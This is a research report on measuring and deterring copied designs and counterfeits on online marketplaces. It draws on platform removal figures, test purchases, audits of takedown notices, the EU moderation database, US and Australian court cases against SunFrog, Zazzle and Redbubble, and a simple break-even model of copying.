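Etsy closed 26,754 accounts in 2024, but one person can own many accounts. If Etsy closes five of a copier's shops and the copier opens a new one each time, the total rises by five while the number of active copiers stays the same. According to EcommerceBytes, Etsy said it was already using technology in 2014 to detect known abusers opening new accounts, but Etsy doesn't publish how many it catches.

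Amazon publishes a figure like this, and it is ambiguous in the same way as a falling removal count. The company said it stopped more than 700,000 attempts by bad actors to open selling accounts in 2023, down from 6 million in 2020. Many bad actors may have given up, as Amazon believes, but others may have learned to get past the checks.

A repeat-infringer policy works best against established sellers, who already had reason to be careful, because they lose the most when a platform closes their shop. An Etsy seller with 4,000 good reviews and a steady place in search results loses years of work, while someone who opened a shop on Monday and filled it with copied shirts loses a few hours' work and perhaps some money that the platform is holding. Platforms can make the policy more effective against disposable shops by making new accounts harder to open or less useful in their first weeks,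 and US and European law now pushes them to check some sellers' identities.

### Fees, caps and photographs

In early 2024 Etsy began charging a seller onboarding fee, which it says supported stronger security checks and verification. The number of active sellers fell by 1.4 million that year. The fee may have driven out throwaway shops and so reduced notices, but the 2023 clean-up and a weaker market could have had the same effect. Etsy credits its improved checks on new sellers with part of the 16% drop in buyers asking for help with orders. It doesn't claim that the checks reduced copying, although checks that deter dishonest sellers should also deter some copiers.

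Listing fees are a separate barrier. Etsy has long charged 20 cents to list an item for four months, so posting 1,000 copied designs costs $200, while posting them on Redbubble is free. Etsy's fee is enough to discourage someone from uploading 100,000 images in the hope that a few sell, but it does little to prevent relisting. If a copied shirt earns the seller $5 after costs, one sale pays for relisting the design 25 times.

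Etsy advises sellers who think a removal was mistaken to appeal before creating a new listing, since this may avoid a second violation and another listing fee. The possible second violation is probably the greater worry, because a seller who innocently reposts a drawing could look like a repeat infringer.

Upload caps limit how many designs an account can list. Merch by Amazon has traditionally allowed new accounts ten designs and raised the limit as the designs sold. This undermines the usual approach of uploading hundreds of designs and profiting from the few that succeed, because a copier limited to ten has to choose well. Caps do less against copiers who can see demand beforehand. The shirt bots of 2019 picked drawings that dozens of people had just asked to buy, so ten designs could be enough. A cap also applies to each account, so its effect depends on how well the platform stops one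 person from opening many accounts.

In October 2026 Etsy began requiring sellers to include at least one unaltered photograph of the real item in every listing, and it also bars listings that bots generate (Rijo, 2026, *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*). The photo rule may matter more for POD than either fee, because POD sellers usually show a computer-made picture of the design on a blank shirt, and many have never handled the product. If Etsy applies the rule to them as written, each new design will require a sample. At $15 a sample, someone listing 1,000 copied designs would need $15,000 on top of the $200 in fees.

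An honest artist with forty designs would pay $600, which is a real cost for a small shop, while a seller who copied both the design and the photograph from the artist's listing might pay nothing. Etsy would then need to work out which shop took the photograph first, and the pin maker's removals suggest that Etsy's systems have trouble with that.

Etsy will enforce the rule partly with AI. Wahba (2026), in *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings*, reports that chief executive Kruti Patel Goyal is tightening the rules on AI listings while using AI to flag violations. Etsy plans to expand removals under the new rules over the coming months, so its removal total will probably rise again whether or not copying increases.

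## What outside samples, test purchases and audits of notices show

Removal totals rise when a platform enforces its rules more strictly, so they can't show how much copying there is. Measuring that requires choosing listings or goods by a known method and examining them. A US government agency, journalists and academics have tried versions of this, mostly with branded goods rather than artists' designs. Legal scholars have also read samples of takedown notices to see how many were sound.

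### Test purchases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used undercover identities to buy 47 branded products from outside sellers on Amazon, Walmart, eBay, Newegg and Sears Marketplace. It then asked the brand owners to test the items without telling them which site or seller each came from. According to GAO's *Agencies Can Improve Efforts to Address Risks Posed by Changing Counterfeits Market* (2018), 20 of the 47 were counterfeit.

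| Product | Bought | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Nike Air Jordan shoes | 15 | 0 |
| Yeti travel mugs | 9 | 6 |
| Urban Decay cosmetics | 13 | 13 |
| Phone chargers with a UL safety mark | 10 | 1 |

The overall rate of 43% depends heavily on what GAO chose to buy, and would have been 21% without the cosmetics. GAO picked four products that customs officers often seize and generally bought the cheapest offers, which probably raised the rate. It also skipped sellers with ratings below 60%, which may have lowered it. GAO calls the sample "nongeneralizable". Finding no fakes among the 15 pairs of shoes is also weak evidence, since a random 15 would contain none about one time in five even if one pair in ten were fake.

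Seller ratings didn't help spot the fakes. GAO received both real and counterfeit goods from sellers rated under 70% and from sellers rated up to 100%. Ratings are probably even less useful in print-on-demand, because a buyer who gets a well-printed shirt has no reason to complain that the design was copied.

*I Hired a Lab to Counterfeit-Test a Dozen Suspicious Beauty Products* (2026) describes a newer test by the product-review site Wirecutter. Its reporter bought 12 products from third-party sellers on Amazon, eBay, Shein and Walmart, and bought from authorized sellers for comparison. After lab tests and expert assessment, Wirecutter concluded that all 12 were either not what they were sold as or questionable for some other reason. The test suggests that shoppers who look for dubious offers can find them, but it doesn't show how common they are among ordinary listings, because the 12 products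 already looked suspicious.

Neither test would work on a copied heron shirt. Both compare a product with the genuine one, and fakes often differ physically, like the travel mug GAO bought whose label misspelled "Made in China". But a copied POD shirt may be printed on the same blank by the same printer as the original, and a laboratory then could not tell them apart.

According to PYMNTS's *Walmart Marketplace Hit by Scammers and Counterfeit Goods*, CNBC investigated sellers as well as goods and found at least 43 sellers on Walmart's marketplace who had used another business's identity to open their accounts. There is no total from which to calculate a rate. Such accounts matter for repeat-infringer policies because a platform that closes one records a strike against the wrong business.

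### Searching eBay for known fakes

Test purchases are slow, so Soldner, Plum and colleagues (2024), in *From cryptomarkets to the surface web*, tried to automate part of the work. In June 2021 they copied the details of 453 counterfeits, mostly watches, jewellery and accessories, from four cryptomarkets, which are hidden online markets where sellers openly advertise goods as fake. They searched eBay for each product's name, after deleting words such as "replica", and collected the first page of results. They gathered about 66,000 listings that summer and 69,000 when they repeated the searches in November.

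Software then scored how closely each eBay listing's text and photographs resembled those of the fake. To decide how much weight to give each measure, the researchers asked 220 people to rate 1,000 pairs of listings on how likely they were to show exactly the same product. The raters hardly agreed, with an agreement score of 0.16, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

Finally, the researchers checked the 50 top-ranked pairs from each round by eye, along with 50 random pairs from the rest. Among the top-ranked pairs, 8 seemed identical in the summer and 3 in November, compared with 2 and 1 among the random pairs. The software's choices were therefore better than chance, with 11 matches in 100 against 3, but its top 50 probably missed most of the matches. If the summer's random pairs were typical, roughly 2,600 of the 66,000 pairs were identical. The sample is too small for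 a precise estimate, but its two matches ranked 4,617th and 13,149th, so a check of only the top-ranked pairs would have missed them.

The main weakness, which Soldner and colleagues acknowledge, is that their system can't tell whether an eBay product is counterfeit, even when a match is "identical". One match paired a $300 fake Rolex with an eBay watch priced at $12,500, and another paired a $450 fake Audemars Piguet with one at $215,997. The eBay watches may well have been genuine, with the cryptomarket sellers using pictures of the real model to advertise their fakes.

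The fall from 8 matches to 3 is also poor evidence that eBay had removed fakes. The researchers collected the fakes only once, so their list was four months old by November. eBay had changed its pages by then, and the second round was missing most of the product specifications that the software used to compare text.

Of the five product types, clothes had the lowest similarity scores in both rounds, and none appeared in either top 50. Electronics did best, perhaps because their listings give model numbers and memory sizes. An illustrator's shirt has no such identifiers, and a copier can give the design any title, so a search that starts from product names would miss many copied designs before the software compared any pictures.

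### How often notices are wrong

Etsy's rejection rate, 15% in 2024, largely reflects whether notices meet its formal requirements. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) and a team of law students read a large number of notices to find out how often they were doubtful in substance. They used the Lumen archive, to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. The archive's notices from May to October 2013 contained over 108 million requests, each to remove one item.

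The researchers drew 1,826 requests at random and judged 28.4% of them questionable. In about 4%, the reported page didn't match the copyrighted work at all. For example, the British record-industry body BPI reported a page about the film *House of Usher* in a notice meant to protect a song by the singer Usher. The reported material was hard to locate in 10.6%, and 4.6% didn't properly identify the original work. Fair use, which in US law permits some unlicensed copying, for instance in a parody, was a possible defense in 7.3%. Some requests had more than one problem.

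Nearly all of these requests went to Google Web Search, and most were sent by software on behalf of entertainment companies. The researchers therefore took a separate random sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where individuals and small businesses sent most of the notices themselves. These senders, who included photographers and visual artists, are much more like the people who report copied shirts.

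A larger share of their requests, 70.2%, was also questionable. More than half of the sample came from one woman, whom the researchers call Ella Miller. She was mostly trying to remove writing about her that she considered defamatory or harassing, which is not a copyright matter. Without her requests, the questionable share was 36.8%. Nearly one in six of the remaining requests appeared to complain about something that copyright doesn't cover, and one in nine raised a fair use question.

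A request marked "questionable" was not necessarily invalid. The reviewers flagged possible fair uses without deciding whether a court would accept them, and a vague notice may still identify a real copy. Other choices lowered the figures. In 26% of the main sample, the reported material was no longer available, and the reviewers assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected. The 4% figure for outright mismatches is the most reliable, but it is probably too low.

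Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* criticizes press reports that treated the study as showing that almost 30% of all takedown requests were faulty. It notes that most of the notices were sent to Google, which had helped pay for the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed the gift, said that no funder had reviewed the results before publication, and warned readers not to extend them to all notices. Google's dominance in the sample still matters for POD because a search engine only links to a page and has no duty to tell its owner about a removal, while a marketplace hosts the listing and must tell the seller. The 28.4% is therefore a poor guide to notices sent to Redbubble. The 36.8% is a somewhat better one, but it is from 2013 and doesn't cover a marketplace either.

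Doubtful notices were common before automation too. Urban and colleagues cite an earlier study of 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people usually wrote each one individually. Nearly 10% did not meet the legal requirements, and another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself. Web forms have since made missing signatures and statements rare, but they don't stop people from claiming work they don't own or that copyright doesn't protect.

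Abuse by business rivals hardly appears in these samples. Urban and colleagues mention one request in the main sample that seemed to target a competitor. Such abuse could easily be more common on a POD marketplace, where two sellers of heron shirts compete for the same searches. Either can remove the other's listing for at least a couple of weeks by filling in a form. Measuring this abuse would require notices from the marketplaces.

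### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a record of every moderation decision in a public database. Each record falls into one of 17 categories, including intellectual property, so in principle anyone could count the listings that each marketplace removed for copying.

In practice the count would mean little, because marketplaces can file the same kind of removal under different categories. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) notes an earlier estimate that over 99.8% of records cite the platform's own terms rather than a law, and that one of the categories is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". A marketplace that removes a copied shirt could truthfully file it there or under intellectual property, since its terms forbid infringement, and no rule determines which to choose.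 If one marketplace files 10,000 copied shirts under intellectual property and another files the same number under the catch-all category, only the first will appear to have a copying problem.

Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, sort the written policies of 31 large services, six of them in e-commerce, into the database's categories. It labelled 753 passages as intellectual property and put 313 of those in the catch-all category as well. The model assigned categories too freely, and only about 30% of its labels agreed with a human reader's in a check of 75 passages. The count of 313 is therefore probably too high, but the overlap between the two categories is clear from their official descriptions alone.

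For privacy reasons, the records leave out the removed content, so outsiders can't check whether a shirt really was a copy. They can't even tell whether the item was a shirt or a handbag unless the platform fills in optional fields, which platforms seldom do.

The records may also be inaccurate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million records from the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports, after the EU had standardized the format of those reports. All eight platforms studied had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some used different procedures for the database and the reports, and submitted conflicting information. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.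 The study covers only social media, so marketplaces' data may be better or worse. A single marketplace's filings could still reveal a trend if it labelled removals consistently, though the trend would be ambiguous in the same way as Etsy's totals.

### The sample nobody has published

No published study seems to have checked a random sample of listings from a POD marketplace for copies. The nearest equivalent is about Pinterest, where users collect and share images. *The Pin-Bang Theory* (2013) examined 100 random images whose files named an artist and found that 46 carried no credit to the copyright holder. Pinterest isn't a shop, though, and the figure doesn't measure infringement, because an image can be credited but used without permission, or the reverse.

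A useful print-on-demand sample would have to come from the whole catalogue, because the platform's ranking skews search results. Redbubble could draw one easily, and an outsider might manage it by trying random listing numbers, if the platform numbers its listings. The sample should also count sales. Only about one in 15 of Articore's designs sells in a year, so 2,000 random designs would include about 130 that sold that year. A second sample, drawn from orders, would show how much of the money goes to copiers.

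Two reviewers would then search the web for earlier versions of each design and ask the apparent original artist whether the seller had permission. They would record exact copies and knockoffs separately. They would miss some copies, particularly where the original was never online, so the organizers should secretly add some designs they already know to be copied. Suppose the reviewers found 30 copies among the 2,000 listings and caught 60% of the planted ones. The best estimate would be 50 copies, or 2.5% of listings, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider after accounting for uncertainty in the 60% figure.

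*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes samples that auditors take before a platform moderates content, which show what people upload, from samples taken afterwards, which show what users see. A platform could sample 2,000 new uploads before its automated checks, identify the copies, and check six months later which were still on sale. The share remaining would measure enforcement much more directly than removal totals do, and a search for the missing designs under other accounts would give a relisting rate.

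EU law requires independent audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the audit rules list sampling as a method. Most print-on-demand companies are probably too small to be covered, but reviewing a sample of designs doesn't take much labor. At 15 minutes a design, two people could each review 2,000 designs in about 500 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work.

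## What court records show about print-on-demand companies

Outsiders can't see a POD company's complaint queue, but a rights holder who sues can make the company describe it under oath. Court opinions therefore include details that transparency reports leave out, such as how many days a removal took and whether anyone looked at a design before printing it. The opinions are also skewed, because each side presents the facts that help it and judges see only the disputes that someone paid to litigate.

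### Harley-Davidson and SunFrog

SunFrog, a company in Gaylord, Michigan, printed designs uploaded by users on shirts, hats and mugs, and kept 54.5% of the price of each sale. In October 2016 the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson began reporting products to SunFrog that carried its names and logos. By May 2017 it had sent at least 70 complaints with links to well over 800 items. SunFrog removed the items, but in 2018 Judge J. P. Stadtmueller found in *H-D U.S.A., LLC v. SunFrog, LLC* that the company had willfully counterfeited Harley's trademarks.

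SunFrog usually took two to seven days to remove a listing. In one batch of 548 products, 78% stayed up for at least three days and 35% for at least four. The user agreement allowed SunFrog to continue filling orders for a product after a complaint and to keep the seller's commission. Removed products still appeared in the site's search results, and shoppers who clicked an old Facebook link to one landed on SunFrog's other products. Most of SunFrog's sales came from Facebook advertising, so after a takedown the company kept much of the traffic that the copied design had attracted.

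The designs also remained available after Harley complained. SunFrog kept uploads in a shared database, where any seller could put them on new products. On March 31, 2017, Harley complained about products that included three designs, which SunFrog then said it had removed. By May 15, dozens of new products with the same designs were on sale. Sellers Harley had already named, such as "BW999", kept selling.

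Harley sued on May 19. SunFrog told the court on June 21 that it no longer displayed or sold anything with Harley's marks. A day later, 93 of the 115 designs Harley listed in its court papers were still available. More than 40 of the 93 had a Harley trademark in the title or description, so SunFrog's staff could have found them by searching for those trademarks. On July 31 the court issued an injunction. Harley's lawyers then wrote to SunFrog six times between August and November about products that violated it.

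SunFrog blamed the volume of uploads, which peaked at about 150,000 designs a day. In November 2017 it took steps to block the bots that it suspected of creating many of them, and uploads fell to about 10,000 a day. If the volume was still near its peak until then, bots had been making roughly 14 of every 15 uploads. The drop also made human checking affordable. At two minutes a design and $20 an hour, checking every upload would cost $36.5 million a year at 150,000 a day and about $2.4 million at 10,000 a day.

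Christopher Carol, SunFrog's in-house lawyer, described several other measures. The company blocked uploads whose descriptions contained risky words. Some sellers then put the words inside the picture instead, so SunFrog added software that reads text in images. It closed 3,394 accounts in four years. It found that the best way to keep out banned sellers was to refuse new accounts with the same payment details, which makes sense because a copier can invent a name but still wants to be paid. Carol gave almost no dates, so we can't tell which measures SunFrog had in place when Harley was complaining.

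The case involved 64 combinations of a trademark and a type of product, so at $2 million each, Stadtmueller could award at most $128 million. He awarded $300,000 for each combination, or $19.2 million in total, partly because SunFrog had made "slow but significant progress" and partly because the maximum would probably have closed the company.

His opinion put SunFrog's 2017 revenue at over $150 million, but for that year it cites only a July newspaper article projecting "up to $150 million". The figure for 2016 was about $100 million, so the award equaled about ten weeks of that year's sales. The opinion doesn't give SunFrog's profit from Harley designs, so it is unclear whether the company lost money on them overall. SunFrog gathered little evidence of its own and left much of Harley's account unchallenged.

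The injunction against SunFrog covered "confusingly similar" marks as well as exact ones. Law professor Eric Goldman argues in his blog post *Trademark Injunction Issued Against Print-on-Demand Website* that SunFrog would need people to check every upload to comply fully. He also objects that the order made no exception for parody. A word filter can't tell a fake Harley shirt from a joke about Harley riders, and a company facing contempt of court has a strong incentive to block both.

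### Greg Young Publishing and Zazzle

Zazzle had a better record than SunFrog. Greg Young Publishing, a one-man company that licenses paintings, sued Zazzle in 2016 over images such as "Visit Cuba" and "Napa Valley" that users had uploaded and Zazzle had printed on products. The publisher's witness agreed that Zazzle removed every image he reported.

In a May 2017 order in *Greg Young Publishing v. Zazzle*, the trial court held that the copyright safe harbor did not cover goods that Zazzle had made. Zazzle admitted that it profited directly from the infringing sales, so it would lose the protection if it could control them. It argued that it couldn't, because production was effectively automatic once its content team had approved an order. The court replied that the team could have rejected the order, and that a fully automatic process would only mean that Zazzle had chosen not to use its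 control.

Under the order, the safe harbor could still cover images that Zazzle displayed but never printed. Zazzle could therefore still be protected for an unsold copy of the heron, but might lose that protection for the same listing with the first sale. Proskauer's *Online Willful Infringement Standard Clarified* (2019) counts this among a small number of rulings that take print-on-demand companies outside the safe harbor.

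In *Greg Young Publishing v. Zazzle* (2017), Zazzle had conceded by the August trial that 35 images infringed, so the jury had to decide only the damages and whether the infringement was willful. According to the October ruling, Zazzle had 30 to 50 people enforcing its policy. It required users to promise that they had the rights to each image, and asked for more information when it doubted them. It had once searched its site by keyword for more copies of the publisher's works, and the publisher had thanked it. But other users kept uploading the same images, and the publisher had to keep sending notices.

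The jury awarded $460,800, in separate amounts for each image ranging from $200 to $66,800. Five of the amounts were above $30,000, the limit unless infringement is willful. The trial judge decided that no reasonable jury could have found willfulness, given Zazzle's policy, its staff and its response to every notice. He cut the five awards to $30,000 each, reducing the total by $109,700.

The Ninth Circuit's *Greg Young Publishing, Inc. v. Zazzle, Inc.* (2019) restored the full amount because the court found enough evidence that Zazzle had knowingly relied on oversight that didn't work. The publisher had given Zazzle a catalogue of its images, but Zazzle never passed it to the team that checked orders, and it kept selling products with all five works at issue. Zazzle relied on users' promises although it knew some were false. One user who had offered over 2,000 infringing products kept an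 account, and Zazzle changed nothing about the system in two years.

The trial judge had focused on whether Zazzle answered each complaint, while the appeals court looked at what Zazzle did once it knew that answering complaints wasn't enough. Zazzle had answered every complaint from this publisher, but the publisher was still finding new copies of its paintings. A transparency report giving only the share of the publisher's valid notices that led to removal would have shown 100%.

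The publisher won, but the award was about 16% of what it had asked for at trial. Zazzle's final settlement offer of $525,000, including legal fees, was more than the publisher's net recovery even after the appeal, so under the rules the publisher was liable for some of Zazzle's costs. The trial court also refused to make Zazzle pay the publisher's legal fees, although the Ninth Circuit left room for the publisher to ask again.

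### Redbubble in the United States

Redbubble sends its printing to outside firms, and three American cases have turned partly on that arrangement.

Ohio State University found its logos on Redbubble products in 2017 and sent a letter demanding that the company stop. Redbubble asked it to identify each design. The university sent photographs of nine items, Redbubble replied that it needed web addresses or similar information, and the correspondence ended. Judge John Nalbandian (2021) wrote in *The Ohio State Univ. v. Redbubble, Inc* that Redbubble never removed the products. The university, whose licensing program brought in over $100 million in seven years, could surely have found the nine web addresses, but Redbubble had the photographs and didn't search its own site for the designs.

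The trial court ruled for Redbubble. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed that ruling without finding Redbubble liable. It sent the case back because the record contained too little information about Redbubble's part in making and selling the goods.

The games company Atari complained to Redbubble once, in 2011, and then sued in 2018, according to Morgan Lewis' *Jury Finds for Online Marketplace over Atari in Trademark Infringement Case* (2021). Redbubble presented evidence that it removed potentially infringing designs quickly once the suit began. According to Reed Smith (2021), Atari's licensing director told jurors that Redbubble had sold hundreds of unlicensed products. James Toy, the Redbubble lawyer who later compared takedowns to whack-a-mole, testified that the company used both manual and automated reviews. On November 4, 2021, the jury cleared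 Redbubble of every claim. Reed Smith considers Toy's testimony arguably essential, though Atari's seven years without another complaint may also have helped Redbubble.

Brandy Melville, a clothing brand, had won a case against Redbubble before a different California jury that June. Its lawyers give their account in Wesley, Venezia and colleagues (2024), *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, a request for the Supreme Court to hear the case, which also reprints the Ninth Circuit's opinion. In May 2018 Brandy Melville wrote that Redbubble was selling products with its trademarks, gave a few examples, and said a search for its name would turn up many more. Redbubble removed the examples and asked for any others. Brandy Melville sent a second notice the next day and sued a year later.

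Redbubble's written policy at the time was to remove only designs specifically identified in a valid notice, and it included the words "We generally don't go looking for similar works". Brandy Melville's lawyers say that trademark-infringing designs made up a quarter of Redbubble's business and that Redbubble knew this. If that is right, the company had a strong financial reason not to look, but the figure comes from its opponent in the lawsuit. The lawyers also say that after the trial Redbubble stopped shoppers from searching by brand name, a change it could presumably have made earlier.

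In Brandy Melville's trademark suit against Redbubble, the jury awarded $520,000. The trial judge threw out $300,000 of it because he thought the products that carried one of the trademarks were too unlike Brandy Melville's own. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit set aside the rest of the judgment and told him to reconsider both parts. Much like the court in *Tiffany v. eBay*, it held that a platform is liable for helping infringers only if it knows of specific infringements or specific infringers. "Willful blindness", in which a company suspects infringement and deliberately avoids learning about it, must also concern specific infringements or infringers. In a companion ruling, the court found that Redbubble had reasonably removed the listings Atari told it about.

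Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Highlights the Messy Law of Contributory Trademark Infringement Online* reports that the trial judge reviewed the evidence again under the stricter rule in April 2024 and upheld the finding that Redbubble was liable to Brandy Melville. Brandy Melville had shown that Redbubble put relatively little money and staff into moderation and checked only a third of products for infringement, even though it recognized that many probably infringed. The judge thought a jury could reasonably conclude that Redbubble had not made a genuine effort.

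The Ninth Circuit said that removing reported listings and acting against repeat infringers "may well be sufficient", and Redbubble did remove what Brandy Melville reported. The trial judge still considered how much of the site Redbubble checked on its own initiative. Goldman calls the outcome a net loss for defendants. He also notes that the Ninth Circuit didn't say how detailed a trademark notice must be, and asks whether a brand could announce that a certain product always infringes and leave the platform to find every copy.

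An illustrator who has never licensed her drawings could truthfully send a similar announcement. It would help only if the platform could recognize the drawings, whereas anyone can search for the name "Brandy Melville".

### Redbubble's screening and the Hells Angels

The Hells Angels motorcycle club sued Redbubble in Australia over designs that used its trademarks, and the case reached the Full Court of the Federal Court as *Redbubble Ltd v Hells Angels Motorcycle Corporation (Australia) Pty Limited* (2024). The court record includes figures on Redbubble's screening that are missing from its owner's accounts. Redbubble screened designs for 477 rights holders, and it had moderated about two million artworks and closed over one million accounts.

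These large totals show that Redbubble's practice went well beyond the policy that Brandy Melville's lawyers quoted. The third of products in the California ruling is more informative, because totals don't show how much the company left unchecked. The number of rights holders is also small for a site of this size. Articore counted 468,000 artists who sold something on Redbubble in the year to June 2026. Even if the program had since doubled and every place in it had gone to a working artist, it would cover about one artist in 500. Most of the places probably belong to companies with famous names and legal departments. A typical illustrator has to find and report copies of her work herself.

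The two totals work out to about two moderated artworks per closed account. That could mean that copiers spread their uploads over many small accounts, so that losing one hardly matters. It could equally mean that Redbubble closed many accounts for spam or fraud unrelated to copied designs. Separate counts by reason would show which explanation is right.

Redbubble also had an image-matching tool that matched only identical images. It could help against sellers who relisted a design by uploading the same file again, the problem SunFrog's and Zazzle's opponents complained about most. It would not catch redrawn or regenerated copies, and a seller who knew how it worked could probably evade it by changing the picture slightly.

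The trial judge awarded the Hells Angels A$78,250 for Redbubble's infringement, and the appeal judges cut this to A$100, a nominal sum that recognises the infringement without compensating for any significant loss. Because the damages are so small, the pressure on a platform in a case like this comes from legal bills and any injunction.

The appeal judges split over the injunction, which is hard to word when users upload the designs. If a court forbids the platform to display a trademark, the platform breaks the order whenever a user uploads it, even if staff remove the design within the hour. If the order excuses a platform that removes designs when someone reports them, it mostly requires what the platform already does. The California judge faced the same problem in the Brandy Melville case. He declined to sign the brand's draft because it would have made Redbubble liable for every future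 infringement, whether or not Redbubble knew about it, and narrowed the injunction.

As a middle course, a court could order specific measures, such as screening every upload against a list of trademarks and reporting how many infringing uploads the screening missed. Compliance would then depend on what the company did, which an outsider could check.

### Why courts disagree about who the seller is

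Which trademark rules apply to a print-on-demand shirt depends on who sells it. A company that sells or makes an infringing shirt is liable for trademark infringement even if it did not know about the infringement, although not knowing can reduce the damages. If the uploader is the seller, the company can be liable only for helping the uploader infringe, which generally requires knowledge of the particular infringement. American courts have treated SunFrog and Redbubble differently, and Redbubble's results have varied from case to case.

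| Case | Who printed the goods | How the court or jury treated the company |
|---|---|---|
| Harley-Davidson v. SunFrog, 2018 | SunFrog | As the seller and directly liable |
| Greg Young v. Zazzle, 2017 | Zazzle | As the maker, with no copyright safe harbor for goods sold |
| Ohio State v. Redbubble, 2021 | Outside firms | As more than a passive go-between, but with too few facts to decide liability |
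| Atari v. Redbubble, 2021 | Outside firms | As a go-between, with the designers as the sellers |
| Brandy Melville v. Redbubble, 2020–2024 | Outside firms | Not as the direct infringer, but liable for helping |

The companies' role in printing the goods explains part of the pattern. SunFrog compared itself to eBay, but Judge Stadtmueller answered that eBay never makes or ships the goods, while SunFrog's employees ran the printers, packed the shirts and took the payments. He also rejected the idea that SunFrog was merely a vending machine, because its staff could see what they were printing.

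Redbubble never owns the shirts sold on its site, and its staff never see them, because an outside firm prints and ships them. But each shirt is made only after a customer orders it from Redbubble, and it arrives in Redbubble packaging with a Redbubble tag. The Sixth Circuit gave these last facts a lot of weight. Judge Nalbandian wrote that the key distinction is how far a company presents itself as the seller or identifies the goods as its own. Unlike an eBay shopper, who can see that she is buying from a stranger, a Redbubble shopper may think she is buying from Redbubble.

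In a 2021 ruling in the Atari case, quoted by Proskauer lawyers Freeman, Mollod and Cramer, the judge found that Redbubble matched neither an auction house nor a manufacturer. That left the jury to decide who the seller was. According to Winston & Strawn's *Atari Loses IP Suit Against Online Marketplace*, the jurors decided that the individual designers were the sellers. Such a verdict binds only the parties, and another jury could reasonably decide the opposite on the same evidence.

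Atari then asked the Ninth Circuit to decide whether Redbubble is the seller. Filewrapper's *Atari's Trademark Troubles with Redbubble* (2023) reports that the court held it had no jurisdiction to review the ruling that had sent the direct claim to trial. Brandy Melville's direct claims had ended before its trial, so its appeal concerned only liability for helping others infringe, and neither appeal settled the question. Crowell & Moring's *Trademark* (2022) quotes Andrew Avsec, a partner at the firm, predicting that the conflicting decisions of 2021 would bring more lawsuits.

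Ohio State added to the confusion by arguing only that Redbubble infringed directly. The Sixth Circuit said the university might have a strong argument that Redbubble was liable for its sellers' infringement as their business partner, but refused to consider it because the university hadn't raised it in the trial court. Copyright cases add a different test. In the Zazzle case, the safe harbor depended on whether the company could control the infringing sales, which a company may well be able to do without being the seller.

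These distinctions matter more to the companies than to the artist. SunFrog and Redbubble offered uploaders nearly the same service, and a copied shirt harms the artist just as much whoever owns the printer. If courts hold the printer's owner liable even without notice of the copying, a company can lower its risk by contracting out the printing, without catching any more copies. The Sixth Circuit's approach is harder to avoid, because a company would have to stop putting its own brand on the goods.

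### Whose cases reach court

Owners like Harley-Davidson brought most of the cases above, partly because they can afford lawyers. Harley earned over $400 million in licensing royalties between 2005 and 2016 and had a brand protection manager to document what SunFrog was selling. A registered trademark also gives owners access to statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require proof of loss. Harley could multiply them across 64 combinations of marks and products.

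An artist can also win statutory damages of up to $150,000 a work for willful copying, but usually only if she registered the work before the copying began. Otherwise she can claim her losses and the infringer's profits from her design, which may be small. The artist Steven Gardner sued the POD company CafePress over a wildlife picture that a user had put on its products, and JD Supra's *CafePress Tchotchkes May Not Get Digital Millennium Copyright Act Protection* reports that CafePress had sold about $6,000 worth before it removed them. At the 13% share of revenue that Articore pays its creators, the royalty on those sales would be about $780. Even $6,000 would pay for very little of a federal lawsuit.

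Joseph Tomelleri, another individual, filed a copyright suit against Zazzle in 2013. In *Tomelleri v. Zazzle, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas was still deciding which claims could go to trial. Greg Young's small company did get a verdict, but it couldn't sue over the work of one of its two artists. The company was that painter's exclusive licensing agent, and its contract let it enforce his copyrights, but the court held that an agent with no ownership of the rights has no standing to sue. An illustrator who hopes her agent will handle copiers should check her contract.

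The court records skew toward brands, which limits what they can show about artists. Many of the designs that SunFrog missed had Harley's name in their titles or descriptions, so the judge had good reason to think the company could have caught them easily. A copied heron design has no brand name attached, and a platform could miss it despite an honest effort. Brands that threaten to sue also get screening, special accounts and replies from lawyers, so a company may look stricter in these records than it does to an illustrator.

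The records also don't show that POD companies in general behave like SunFrog. A rights holder has little reason to sue a company that keeps copies off its site, and a company with a weak defense will often settle before a judge issues an opinion. Zazzle's $525,000 offer is public only because the publisher rejected it.

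## How cheaper copying changes what takedowns can deter

SunFrog removed hundreds of products after Harley-Davidson complained, and sellers kept uploading more. They had little reason to stop if a typical copy earned more before SunFrog removed it than it cost to make. Image generators have made some kinds of copies much cheaper to produce, so a platform now has to remove them much sooner to make copying unprofitable.

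### A break-even model

The simple model here is this report's own. A copied listing costs *c* to make and earns *m* a day until removal. The figure *m* is an average that includes the many listings that never sell. The platform removes listings at a rate λ and closes accounts at a rate μ, both per day. Opening an account costs *R*, which the copier spreads over *n* listings. Copying pays when

*m* / (λ + μ) > *c* + *R*/*n*

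The left side is what a listing earns over its life. If the platform removes 1% of the remaining copies each day, a copy lasts 100 days on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Account closures add to the daily risk, so the average life is 1/(λ + μ) days. The right side is the cost of the listing plus its share of the cost of the account.

This first example leaves out closures and account costs and sets *m* at $0.05 a day, which a copier who clears $5 on each shirt would earn from one sale every 100 days. If the design costs $5 to make, about twenty minutes of someone's work at $15 an hour, the listing must stay up for 100 days to break even. If the design costs $0.25, the listing needs only five days.

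Copying stops being profitable when the daily removal rate reaches *m*/*c*, which is 1% of copies in the first case and 20% in the second. If the cost *c* falls twentyfold, removal must therefore be twenty times faster to deter copying equally.

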